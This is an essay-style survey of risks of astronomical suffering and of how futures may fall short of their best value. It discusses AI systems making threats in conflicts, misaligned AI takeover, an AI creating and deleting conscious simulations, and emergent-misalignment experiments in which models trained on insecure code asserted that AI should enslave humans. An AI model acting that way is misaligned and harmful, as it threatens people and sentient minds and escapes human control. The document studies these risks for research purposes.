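As described earlier, Sotala and Gloor define s-risks by comparing the suffering involved with all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Daniel (2017) used almost the same words in *S-risks*, an introductory talk. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson, 2025) quotes a nearly identical definition from a 2022 book by the researcher Tobias Baumann.

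*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity, uses a different threshold. It defines s-risks as risks of "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large relative to the future suffering that people should expect and could do something about. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adopts this definition and adds that the suffering is intense and involuntary.

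An event can meet one threshold but not the other. Suppose all the suffering in Earth's history comes to 1 unit, and people should expect a million units in the part of the future they can influence. An event that added 1,000 units would cause a thousand times as much suffering as Earth's history, so Sotala and Gloor would call the chance of it an s-risk. It probably would not qualify under the Center's definition, because it would add only 0.1% to the suffering people should already expect. The Center's threshold therefore rises as expected suffering rises. Measuring existential catastrophes from today's expected value has a similar drawback.

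In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) requires the suffering to exceed *current* suffering by several orders of magnitude. That excludes today's factory farms, but it may be much easier to reach than a threshold based on all of history. A century of suffering at a thousand times today's level would equal 100,000 years at today's level, whereas animals have existed for more than 500 million years.

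Anyone estimating the probability of an s-risk has to choose among these definitions. 80,000 Hours' short profile *‘S-risks’* says that the future could easily contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, because many more individuals might exist. But people often use the term for outcomes worse than extinction, which 80,000 Hours guesses are much less likely than extinction.

Sotala and Gloor grade the outcomes by counting lives. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population suffers so much that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history, even if everyone else is happy. In a *net suffering outcome*, mostly miserable lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some moment. If they do so across all the lives that will ever exist, the outcome is *pan-generational*. But counting lives leaves out how intense the happiness or misery is. A world in which 51%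 of people are mildly content and 49% are in agony is not a net suffering outcome, but many people would think it worse than an empty world.

### Digital minds that suffer at work

An economy that runs on obedient digital workers in pain, like the one described earlier, could arise without anyone planning it. Engineers would have to build programs that can suffer, and these would have to be as cheap to copy as other software. Suffering would have to make the workers more useful, or at least be expensive to remove. The people in charge would also have to be unaware of the suffering or unwilling to pay for an alternative.

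Nobody knows whether suffering would be useful to a digital worker. Sotala and Gloor note that pain guides the behaviour of many animals, and suggest that it may have evolved because it was the simplest solution. They also draw on a psychological theory in which negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while positive ones lead people to play, explore and build up skills and friendships. Someone designing millions of worker programs might want only the specific responses, so the workers could have negative emotions without positive ones. But applying a theory of human emotions to software is a big extrapolation, and a program might respond to an error signal just as well without feeling anything.

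Bostrom has suggested that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic, and expects digital copies of human brains to work most of the time but be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on the most productive minds also happening to be happy.

There is better evidence that people would tolerate the suffering. According to figures DiGiovanni cites, farmers worldwide have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and killed about 70 billion in 2020. Most customers do not want the animals to suffer, but they want cheap meat. The preference for low prices could also end factory farming. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument that people are "not evil, just lazy", and would stop buying from factory farms if meat grown from cells cost less. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour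 by costing less. So suffering on a vast scale may depend on whether the cheapest digital workers suffer.

People might also fail to notice the suffering. Daniel imagines a first generation of digital minds that can suffer but are "voiceless", meaning they cannot communicate in written language. Baumann (2017) writes that there is no reliable way to detect sentience, especially in systems very different from human brains, and that scientists failed to recognise it in animals for a very long time.

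Digital minds could suffer in simulations as well. A civilisation might simulate the evolution of life on many kinds of planet to learn what aliens would be like and avoid a dangerous encounter. If the simulations were detailed enough, the animals in them might feel hunger and pain. Removing the pain would take effort and could make the results less accurate. Bostrom uses "mind crime" for the related case of an AI system that creates conscious simulations of people, experiments on them and then deletes them. Sotala and Gloor also mention games, where players today routinely kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents that might be sentient in a future game.

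An AI system concerned with happiness might still cause suffering on a vast scale. Bostrom once estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second that space colonisation is delayed. A system that took this figure literally, and gave happiness and suffering equal weight, might launch robots that suffer rather than delay colonisation to design ones that do not.

### Threats and conflict

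Daniel retells an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man named Matt wants Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, to run her owner's smart home. She refuses, so he speeds up time for her, and she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt makes her suffer only as a means of getting her to comply.

If one powerful agent cares about suffering and another does not, the indifferent one could threaten to create vast numbers of tormented minds unless it gets what it wants. The threat need not cause any suffering if it works, but if it fails, the agent that made it may carry it out so that others will believe its future threats.

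Suppose a threatener would gain 10 from a successful threat and lose 2 by carrying out a failed one. If it expects the target to give in 20% of the time, its average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. The threat is therefore worth making to the threatener, even though it will end in suffering four times out of five.

Superhuman AI systems might fail to reach a peaceful bargain even though both sides would do better with one. DiGiovanni argues that rational states have the same incentive and still sometimes go to war, for example because each side hides its strength or cannot bind itself to keep a promise. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor describes suffering created deliberately in conflicts between AI systems as a primary concern of the Center on Long-Term Risk. The AI systems do not need goals of their own for this to happen, because two governments with perfectly obedient systems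 could order them to make the same threats.

One line of research tries to make failed threats less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a 2026 agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, designers might make an AI system care about some harmless event, such as the deletion of a worthless file, exactly as much as a real atrocity. A threatener could then target the file, and nobody would suffer if the threat failed. However, the Center's researchers warn that agents may refuse such arrangements, because each side has more reason to make higher demands if a breakdown in bargaining does less damage.

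### Cruelty and punishment

Some people want others to suffer. DiGiovanni cites research showing that sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, which suggests that cruel people may be unusually inclined to seek power and unusually good at getting it. A sadistic ruler could stay in power by the same means as any other ruler and create new victims at will.

Punishment may be a bigger danger than sadism because many more people approve of it. Many believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even beyond what would deter or reform them. At present, death limits how long anyone can be punished. Sotala and Gloor imagine a society that keeps criminals and other "undesirables" alive indefinitely in order to torture them. They also mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that punished members for "impure thoughts" with rituals amounting to torture. A fanatical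 regime with advanced technology could punish a whole population this way, or copies of one dissident's mind.

A cruel person might be able to cause vast suffering without ruling other humans. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI system whose creators tell it to give every living human a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think some owners would almost certainly use theirs to inflict cruelty on a huge scale. A fair division of space could therefore be disastrous if it did not protect the minds that owners might create.

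AI systems might also develop cruel motives that nobody intended. Daniel argued in 2017 that evil intent accounted for only a tiny part of the danger. His organisation, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, has since taken the possibility more seriously. Its 2026 *Model Persona Research Agenda* widens the center's work to include motives for creating suffering outside conflict. The center now studies how traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness arise in language models.

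Some evidence suggests that training can produce unwanted traits by accident. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on unrelated questions, such as by asserting that AI should enslave humans. In later work, some models gave misaligned answers up to 50% of the time. Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and 15.9% of its answers on the same tests were misaligned. These results show that narrow training can broadly change a model's character, but not that any model wants to create suffering or would do so if it had the power.

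### Wild animals beyond Earth

Wild animals are the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, and many die of hunger, disease or predation. People who love nature might one day want to bring it to lifeless planets. They could reshape a planet to suit Earth's species, or send microbes and let them evolve. DiGiovanni reasons that if people then didn't intervene, each planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history.

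Spreading life to other planets could cause vast suffering whether or not computers can feel, and humans could remain in control throughout. But the motive may be weak, because most of the economic reasons for settling space do not require animals, and digital minds would probably be cheaper to create. The planets would also need to support enough animals for long enough, and life on some of them might never develop beyond microbes.

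Baumann calls suffering "natural" if it occurs without any powerful agent causing it, as it might on planets that already have life. He finds this less worrying than the suffering that people or AI systems might create, because there is so far no evidence of life beyond Earth. If alien animals exist, space travel might let humans help them, but it would also let humans spread suffering further.

### Near misses in alignment

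Most goals an AI system could have give no weight to suffering, so a system pursuing one of them might cause suffering as a by-product but would have no reason to seek it. But happiness and suffering would be central to the goal of a system that had almost learned human values, and a flipped sign in that goal would make the system maximise the opposite of what people value. DiGiovanni describes a minor accident of this kind at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible.

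Less obvious mistakes could also be dangerous. A system might care about all sentient minds but be wrong about what makes them happy. Or it might learn from history and give too much weight to values that its designers would reject. Sotala and Gloor give the example of people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "improper" dreams, and who thought avoiding those dreams was more important than avoiding the pain.

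The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed building systems that never contain a complete description of human values. If such a system's goal were reversed, it would not produce a state worse than death, because it would lack the information needed to identify one. However, it also could not pursue everything people value.

Near misses complicate the case for alignment research. In 2017, Sotala and Gloor recommended such research because most people do not want vast suffering, so AI systems with human values should try to prevent it. DiGiovanni is less sure, because better alignment could also give cruel people a reliable tool or put the future in the hands of humans who do not care about digital minds. The risk from near misses could rise as alignment improves, and fall only once alignment becomes reliable. DiGiovanni also thinks that preventing s-risks may not require full alignment,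 since it might be enough to keep motives such as spite out of AI systems that are otherwise misaligned.

For each mechanism, the table gives an example in which humans are still in control. It also shows when the first five premises of Carlsmith's argument would cover the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Example under human control | When the first five premises cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work and simulations | A company copies obedient workers that suffer | If misaligned AI takes power and then creates such minds |
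| Threats and conflict | Two governments order their AI systems to threaten each other | If the conflict is part of a successful takeover by misaligned AI, or follows one |
| Cruelty and punishment | A regime tortures copies of dissidents | If a misaligned system with cruel motives takes power |
| Spread of wild animals | Settlers seed lifeless planets | Only in the unlikely case that misaligned AI takes power and does the seeding |
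| Near misses | People could correct the system but accept its false idea of happiness | If the system permanently takes power from humans |

### Suffering catastrophes that are not existential

Existential catastrophes overlap with suffering catastrophes, which are s-risks that have come true, but neither category contains the other. A permanent tyranny that relies on tormented digital workers and produces almost nothing of value belongs to both. An asteroid that quickly kills all life on Earth is an existential catastrophe but not a suffering catastrophe, because it would prevent far more suffering than it caused.

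The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of a suffering catastrophe that may not be existential. In a future with 10^35 happy beings, some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. That is a vast amount of suffering, but there are still ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, so most of humanity's potential may remain. Greaves's sadist, whose victims leave no descendants, would also cause a suffering catastrophe that is not existential, if an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. A pandemic that kills millions before people bring it under control is neither a suffering catastrophe nor an existential one.

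Whether a suffering catastrophe is also an existential one depends on ethics. Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, but a passage revised in 2019 allows for exceptions. It describes a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone could regard this as humanity's full potential only if they thought the happiness outweighed the suffering. For someone who thinks nothing could outweigh suffering on that scale, nearly every suffering catastrophe would also be existential.

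Preventing human extinction may do little to prevent s-risks, and vice versa. Daniel gives the example of a superintelligent AI system that is certain to shut down after a thousand years. The shutdown would not help humans the system had already killed, but it would stop suffering that might otherwise have gone on for billions of years. Conversely, a disaster shelter might save humanity from extinction without making vast suffering any less likely. Human extinction would not rule out an s-risk, since surviving AI systems could still create minds that suffer.

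### Worse than extinction

Many people think some lives are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with serious illnesses, most of whom said that relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. The patients were partly imagining these conditions, and people often adapt better than they expect. But some people with terrible illnesses choose euthanasia where the law permits it. Similarly, the existence of a whole civilisation might be worse than there being no civilisation at all.

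The value of a future with vast suffering can depend on how much weight suffering gets. Suppose a civilisation uses 99% of its resources well and 1% in ways that produce suffering, and that an ideal civilisation is worth 1 and extinction 0. If suffering gets the same weight as good things, the civilisation is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, which is nearly ideal. If suffering gets 100 times as much weight, it is worth 0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction.

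More generally, if a share s of resources produces suffering and suffering has a weight of k, the value is

V = (1 − s) − k × s.

This falls to zero when k = (1 − s)/s. If s is 1%, anyone whose k is above 99 would judge the civilisation worse than extinction. The threshold rises to 999 if s is 0.1%.

Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. They argue that reducing the risk of extinction is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is higher than this rate. In conversation, some prominent members of the effective altruism movement put the ratio at a million to one, which would lead someone with an exchange rate of 100 to strongly favour survival. Althaus and Gloor think a million is far too high, because nobody has enough evidence to be so confident. People who agree about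 ethics can therefore still disagree about whether survival is worth the risk, because they expect different ratios.

The last of Carlsmith's six premises is only that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't distinguish a takeover that leaves a lifeless universe from one that fills the universe with suffering. On the earlier scale, where today's expected value is 10, suppose that all the takeovers in the 5.1% estimate leave a future worth 0. They then reduce expected value by 0.051 × 10, or 0.51. If one in ten instead leads to a future worth −50, the average loss per takeover rises from 10 to 15, and the reduction is about 0.77. The expected loss is 50% higher, but the product of the six premises' probabilities is still 5.1%.

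Raising the credence in premise 6 would not correct this, because we could be certain that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe without knowing how far below zero the value of the outcome might fall. The premise accounts for takeovers that turn out well, but not for those that are worse than extinction.

### The case for priority

DiGiovanni's argument for prioritizing s-risks rests on three claims: people can predictably improve the long-term future, preventing intense suffering is one of the most important ways to do so, and the best way to prevent it is to avoid the worst outcomes. The third claim assumes that much of the expected suffering comes from a few causes that people can influence now. It also assumes that turning a worst case into a typical future would prevent far more suffering than removing all the suffering from a typical one.

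Avoiding the worst futures may also be easier than reaching the best, because people with very different ideas of utopia can agree that a universe of torture would be terrible. In 2022, the 80,000 Hours profile estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on s-risks, and the field is still small. In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget (*Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*), and the Center for Reducing Suffering sought $200,000 (*CRS Fundraiser 2025*).

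Sceptics can argue that the worst outcomes are too unlikely to deserve much attention. Baumann answers that an s-risk could come about in many separate ways, so the total chance may be significant even if each one is improbable. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.6%. But they are not independent, because several require digital minds that can suffer, and nearly all require a civilisation that spreads into space. If all ten depended on a single condition with a 1% chance, the total could not be more than 1%. Baumann's argument is a good reason not to dismiss s-risks just because one scenario sounds far-fetched, but it does not establish how likely they are overall.

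Daniel claims that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, which conflicts with the guess from 80,000 Hours. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Daniel counts futures with vast suffering that are still good overall. S-risks could also matter more than extinction even if they are much less likely. On the scale used above, a 5% chance of extinction reduces expected value by 0.5, while a 0.1% chance of a future worth −1,000 reduces it by about 1. This reasoning may seem too much like Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is a reason to obey religious commands. Daniel and Baumann reply that their argument does not depend on tiny probabilities, because s-risks follow from plausible technologies and have precedents such as factory farming. This is a fair defence for some suffering that is a by-product of work and research, but it is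 weaker for the most extreme outcomes, which have no precedent of remotely the same size.

Another reason for optimism is that many more agents want happiness than want suffering. The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that if some civilisations use resources to produce as much pleasure as possible, and others to produce as much suffering as possible, even a slight tendency towards kindness could put happiness ahead overall. This assumes that the two are equally easy to produce and equally important. It is a good argument against expecting more suffering than happiness, but there could still be an enormous amount of both. Suffering can also result from indifference or failed threats, even if nobody wants it for its own sake.

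The largest scenarios are possible only if computers can feel. Daniel says that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for digital sentience in principle, but this doesn't settle which programs would be sentient. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI system might create huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, it would be easier to avoid. This uncertainty lowers the probability of an s-risk, but it also makes people more likely to miss one. Some s-risks would remain even if digital sentience were impossible, since wild animals could spread through space and a tyranny could keep biological victims alive.

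The deepest disagreement is about ethics. *Suffering-focused ethics* is a group of views that give special priority to preventing suffering. In the milder versions, suffering counts for more than happiness, as in the example with a weight of 100. In the strictest versions, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. A related view, which philosophers call the Asymmetry, is that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

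Classical utilitarians reject suffering-focused views. They think 10^20 happy lives would be as good as 10^20 miserable lives would be bad, so they could accept vast suffering if it made even more happiness possible. The strictest suffering-focused views also seem to imply that a painless end to all life would be better than a wonderful future with a single case of extreme torture, which many people find impossible to believe. Sotala and Gloor, citing Greaves, acknowledge that it is remarkably difficult to construct an acceptable theory on which adding happy people is neutral.

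People can reject all these views and still give s-risks some priority. Vast suffering is bad under nearly every moral theory, while theories differ much more on what would make the future good. Someone unsure which theory is right might therefore prefer to prevent suffering. But moral uncertainty can also be a reason to prevent extinction, because survivors would have time to work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that careful reflection tends to have lost its influence in futures with vast suffering, so survival alone would not preserve that opportunity.

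Knutsson instead argues from the ethics of risk. Speeding to hospital with an injured passenger who will otherwise be in pain for life seems justified, even though it slightly endangers pedestrians, but speeding only to give a passenger more intense pleasure does not. Knutsson argues that it is likewise wrong to expose some beings to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, only so that others can have happy lives. However, every child faces some risk of extreme suffering, so the principle also raises doubts about ordinary parenthood. Anyone who applies it to a civilisation but not to parents will need to explain the difference.

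There is also a practical objection, raised partly by people who work on s-risks. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by DiGiovanni and three co-authors, argues that people often have no idea whether their actions will make the distant future better or worse. It proposes setting aside the consequences that nobody can judge, and concludes that this favours work on nearer problems. In the beginner's guide, DiGiovanni suggested a way around the difficulty. If people could identify a lasting state of the world that was especially prone to s-risks, they would only have to predict how to avoid entering it, not everything that would happen afterwards. He admitted that it might still be very hard to tell which states those are. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* included research on when and how any intervention reliably reduces s-risks.

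## Losing most of the achievable value without a disaster

A future without AI takeover, permanent tyranny or vast suffering, in which people are perfectly content, could still achieve only a small part of the value that was possible for civilisation. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that most futures would turn out this way unless people deliberately aimed for something better.

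Moorhouse and MacAskill measure losses against the best feasible future, the higher of the two baselines compared earlier. They define it as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, a *near-best* future, or eutopia, scores at least 0.9, and a *mostly-great* future scores at least 0.5.

These numbers represent choices between gambles. A future is worth less than 0.5 to someone who would choose a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction over the certainty of that future. The claim that most decent futures fall below 0.5 therefore implies, uncomfortably, that a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that sound wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their claim isn't intuitively obvious. Some people will refuse the gamble because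 extinction would kill everyone now alive, so the test is cleaner if both options are assumed to leave present people unharmed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if, by its standards, a mostly-great future would be very unlikely, say below 1%, when nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcome. They call more forgiving views "easygoing".

### Flaws that people do not notice

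For most of the time since farming began, people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty. Often hardly anyone saw that these things were wrong, and even some of the victims did not. In a 2015 paper, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams gave two reasons to think that present societies are also doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. The first is that most other societies have done so, and ours would be a surprising exception. The second is that a society can go wrong in many separate ways, such as misjudging whose interests count, and has to avoid all of them.

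Moorhouse and MacAskill add that many moral views imply that a catastrophe is happening now. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year. For people who care equally about everyone in the world, the catastrophe is that millions of children are dying of easily preventable diseases. On many religious views, most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. The suffering of farmed animals might by itself outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare over the last few centuries.

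Some of these complaints contradict each other, so they can't all be correct. But if even one is right, the world has lost a large part of the value it could have had. The argument is a weaker guide to the long-term future, because a richer civilisation might fix some of these problems without much effort; better medicine, for instance, would save the children.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call *common-sense utopia*, in which wealth and technology have solved the familiar problems. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

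This future might still be far too small. Humans could eventually reach or affect about 20 billion galaxies. If a happy life there is worth as much as a happy life here, a civilisation that stays around one star misses nearly all the value it could achieve. Its inhabitants would have no reason to notice the loss, because adding people elsewhere would not make their own lives better.

People could also be wrong about what makes a life good. Philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, of getting what one wants, or also of things like knowledge and friendship. This rarely matters in practice today, because health and money help with all of them. But a civilisation that could design new minds would have to choose which to aim for. A universe of blissful machines without knowledge or friendship may be worth almost nothing if those things matter too. If only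 pleasure matters, lives of discovery and friendship would use up resources that could have produced far more bliss.

Similar choices arise about population size. On the total view, the best future might contain a vast number of people whose lives are only modestly good. On "critical-level" views, adding a person improves the world only if their welfare is above some positive level, so the same population could make the world worse. A free society might also ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as nearly every country bans most recreational drugs.

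There is often no choice that every reasonable view would accept. Some of the dangers Moorhouse and MacAskill list are very speculative, such as failing to strike a deal with beings who are simulating our universe. But their examples about population and wellbeing are enough to support their point, because they involve old disagreements that greater wealth would not resolve.

### Value as a product

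To explain how a single mistake could do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future might come from multiplying several factors together. A person's life can work a little like this. Someone with good friends, enough money and an interesting job may still have a bad life because of severe depression.

Suppose there are five independent factors, such as the treatment of digital minds, the size of the population and the variety of lives, and that civilisation gets 60% of the way to the ideal on each. The value of the future is then

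0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08,

or about 8% of the ideal. If value were the average of the five factors, the same civilisation would score 60%. The difference is even larger when one factor fails badly. With four factors at 100% and one at 10%, the product is 10% but the average is 82%.

In Forethought's own version, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. The top 0.1% of futures are worth at least 0.48. The civilisation that scores 60% on everything looks somewhat better measured against that threshold, since its value of 0.08 is about a sixth of 0.48.

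The model's results depend heavily on the factors being independent. A society that reasons well about population ethics will probably also reason well about wellbeing. In the extreme case where all five factors share the same random value, the average future is worth about 0.17, more than five times as much as when they are independent. The chance of a future worth more than 0.5 rises from less than 0.1% to about 13%. The true correlation is probably somewhere in between. The model shows how most futures could fall far short, but it is not evidence that value is a product or that there are five factors.

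### Which ethical views are hard to satisfy

Some views place no limit on how good the universe could be. On the most plausible of these, value is linear in resources, so twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much if people use them equally well. A perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

A civilisation that used every galaxy could still lose most of the achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best ways to use matter and energy to be far better than nearly all the others, just as the largest cities are far larger than typical ones. They cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built yet. But on a linear view, if a civilisation gets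 on average a tenth of the value it could have from each star, its whole future is worth a tenth of the best possible one.

Many people find linear views fanatical, because they imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star. Setting an upper limit on value can avoid this implication, but it makes little practical difference if the limit applies to the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, and it probably contains many other civilisations. Humanity can then change the total amount of good only very slightly, and because a smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, value is still roughly linear in what humanity can affect.

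The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Suppose *x* star systems full of good lives are worth *x*/(*x* + 1). One system is then worth 0.5, ten are worth about 0.91, and no number of systems is worth more than 1. Common-sense utopia is easily good enough by this standard, but the result depends on how bad lives count.

Suppose a civilisation has ten star systems of good lives and one of equally bad lives. A *joint* view subtracts the one bad system from the ten good ones and values the remaining nine at 0.9. A *separate* view applies the formula to the good and the bad individually and gets 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41. A smaller civilisation with five good systems and no bad ones is worth 0.83 on either view. The larger civilisation is therefore better than the smaller one on the joint view but worse on the separate view.

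Counting good and bad separately is extremely demanding. If humanity filled all 10^22 stars within reach with good lives, the good would be worth almost exactly 1, but a single bad star system would cut the total to 0.5. Counting them jointly is much more forgiving, but it also has a strange implication. If a million galaxies of misery exactly balance a million galaxies of happiness, the total is 0, and adding one happy star system raises it to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only views that count jointly and put a low limit on humanity's contribution are easygoing, and that these views are not very plausible.

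They leave out an intermediate case. In the example with one bad star, the separate view is so strict because a single star system is enough to get halfway to the limit. Suppose getting halfway took 1% of all the stars within reach. A civilisation that used 20% of the stars well and 0.1% badly would then be worth about 0.86, so even on a separate view, a civilisation could waste a lot and make some serious mistakes and still achieve most of the possible value. The strictness therefore comes partly from where the limit is, though it would be an odd coincidence if the true limit matched the size of the reachable universe.

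MacAskill has since proposed another bounded view in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He observes that most formal theories favour endless copies of whichever life produces the most welfare per unit of resources, and he thinks a varied future would be better. He compares the possible kinds of experience to points on a dark colour wheel. Each good experience lights up a small area, and further experiences of nearly the same kind add less and less light. On this view, the value of the future depends on how much of the wheel is bright.

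On this view, a civilisation could lose most of the achievable value by repeating one kind of joy, even an extremely good one. It might lose less if groups disagree about how to live, since their different choices could produce different kinds of experience. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes the map of experiences as having a fixed structure, which includes how similar two kinds of experience are and how much value each can contribute. People would have to agree on that structure before they could use the view to compare futures, and that may be no easier than agreeing on what is valuable.

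Someone who is unsure which view is right could try to average the values the views assign. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who divides their confidence equally among an unbounded view and two bounded ones. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first and 0.8 on each of the others, so its average value is about 0.53, just enough for it to count as mostly great.

This method assumes that all three views agree on how much better the best feasible future is than extinction. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the unbounded view more influence, which make the average fussier.

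The choice of method also affects what people should do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans:

| Outcome | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Eutopia | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% |

The simple average strongly favours the cautious plan because one of the bounded views has no limit on how bad a dystopia can be. Comparing the views in pairs favours the ambitious plan, while equalising the spread of each view's values slightly favours the cautious one. Moral uncertainty is therefore a reason to take fussy views seriously, but it does not settle how much risk to accept for a better future.

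### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell set out a simple model of what is at stake in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025). The expected value of the long-term future is roughly

EV ≈ S × F,

where S, for surviving, is the chance of getting through this century without an event that makes a nearly worthless future almost certain. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if that happens. "Nearly worthless" means within 0.001 of zero, on the scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. MacAskill and Trammell treat the chance of surviving later centuries as a constant that present actions do not affect, so it drops out when they compare actions.

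Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which MacAskill says in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) is close to his own view. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to only 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

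These gains are upper limits, not forecasts of what anyone could achieve. By definition, only about one future in 10,000 is as good as the best feasible one, so perfect flourishing would mean making such a future certain. The ratio also depends heavily on the estimates, as the table shows.

| Chance of surviving (S) | Value given survival (F) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
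|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell regard this as a reasonable range and lean towards the higher ratios. Someone who thinks value has strongly diminishing returns would disagree. If a typical surviving future were worth 0.8, as common-sense utopia is on the bounded views above, then with S at 80%, making survival certain would add 0.16, the same as making flourishing perfect. So the case for giving priority to flourishing depends on rejecting easygoing views.

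The boundary between S and F also depends on ethics. On a linear view, a permanent common-sense utopia around one star is worth far less than 0.001, so an event that locked it in would count as a failure to survive, even though everyone would be alive and happy. People with different moral views can therefore give very different values for S even when they agree about what will happen.

Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than the model suggests, because a world that barely escapes one may be badly run in other ways. MacAskill and Trammell imagine two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing of 19%, while the badly run world has a 38% risk and flourishing of 1%. If people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, they are probably in the badly run world, and the future they save has average flourishing of only 1.9%,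 instead of 10%. In this example, removing all the risk would add less than 0.004 to expected value, instead of 0.02. The figures are invented, and danger could come from a difficult technology rather than from bad government, but the example is still a good reason not to treat S and F as unrelated.

### Whether people would converge on what is good

Good outcomes can be common even if very few possibilities lead to them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers design them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people might aim for a great future in the same way. This would require most people with power to discover what is good and care enough to bring it about. Some readers of earlier drafts thought this so likely that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating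 a mostly-great future.

People already agree about the value of many things, such as health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them without agreeing about what ultimately matters. People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, when the Mormon Church was under heavy pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Finally, people have not done much moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more.

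Past moral progress gives only limited reason for optimism. Most people in modern democracies think moral views have improved over the last few centuries, but they would probably think so however history had gone, since it shaped the values they judge by. Progress has also often come from oppressed people organising and protesting, which is impossible for chickens and for people who will never exist because a civilisation stayed small.

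Highly capable AI could correct factual mistakes and find arguments that no human would think of, but people would still have to want such advice. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after thousands of years of reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead. Politicians also choose advisers who broadly agree with them.

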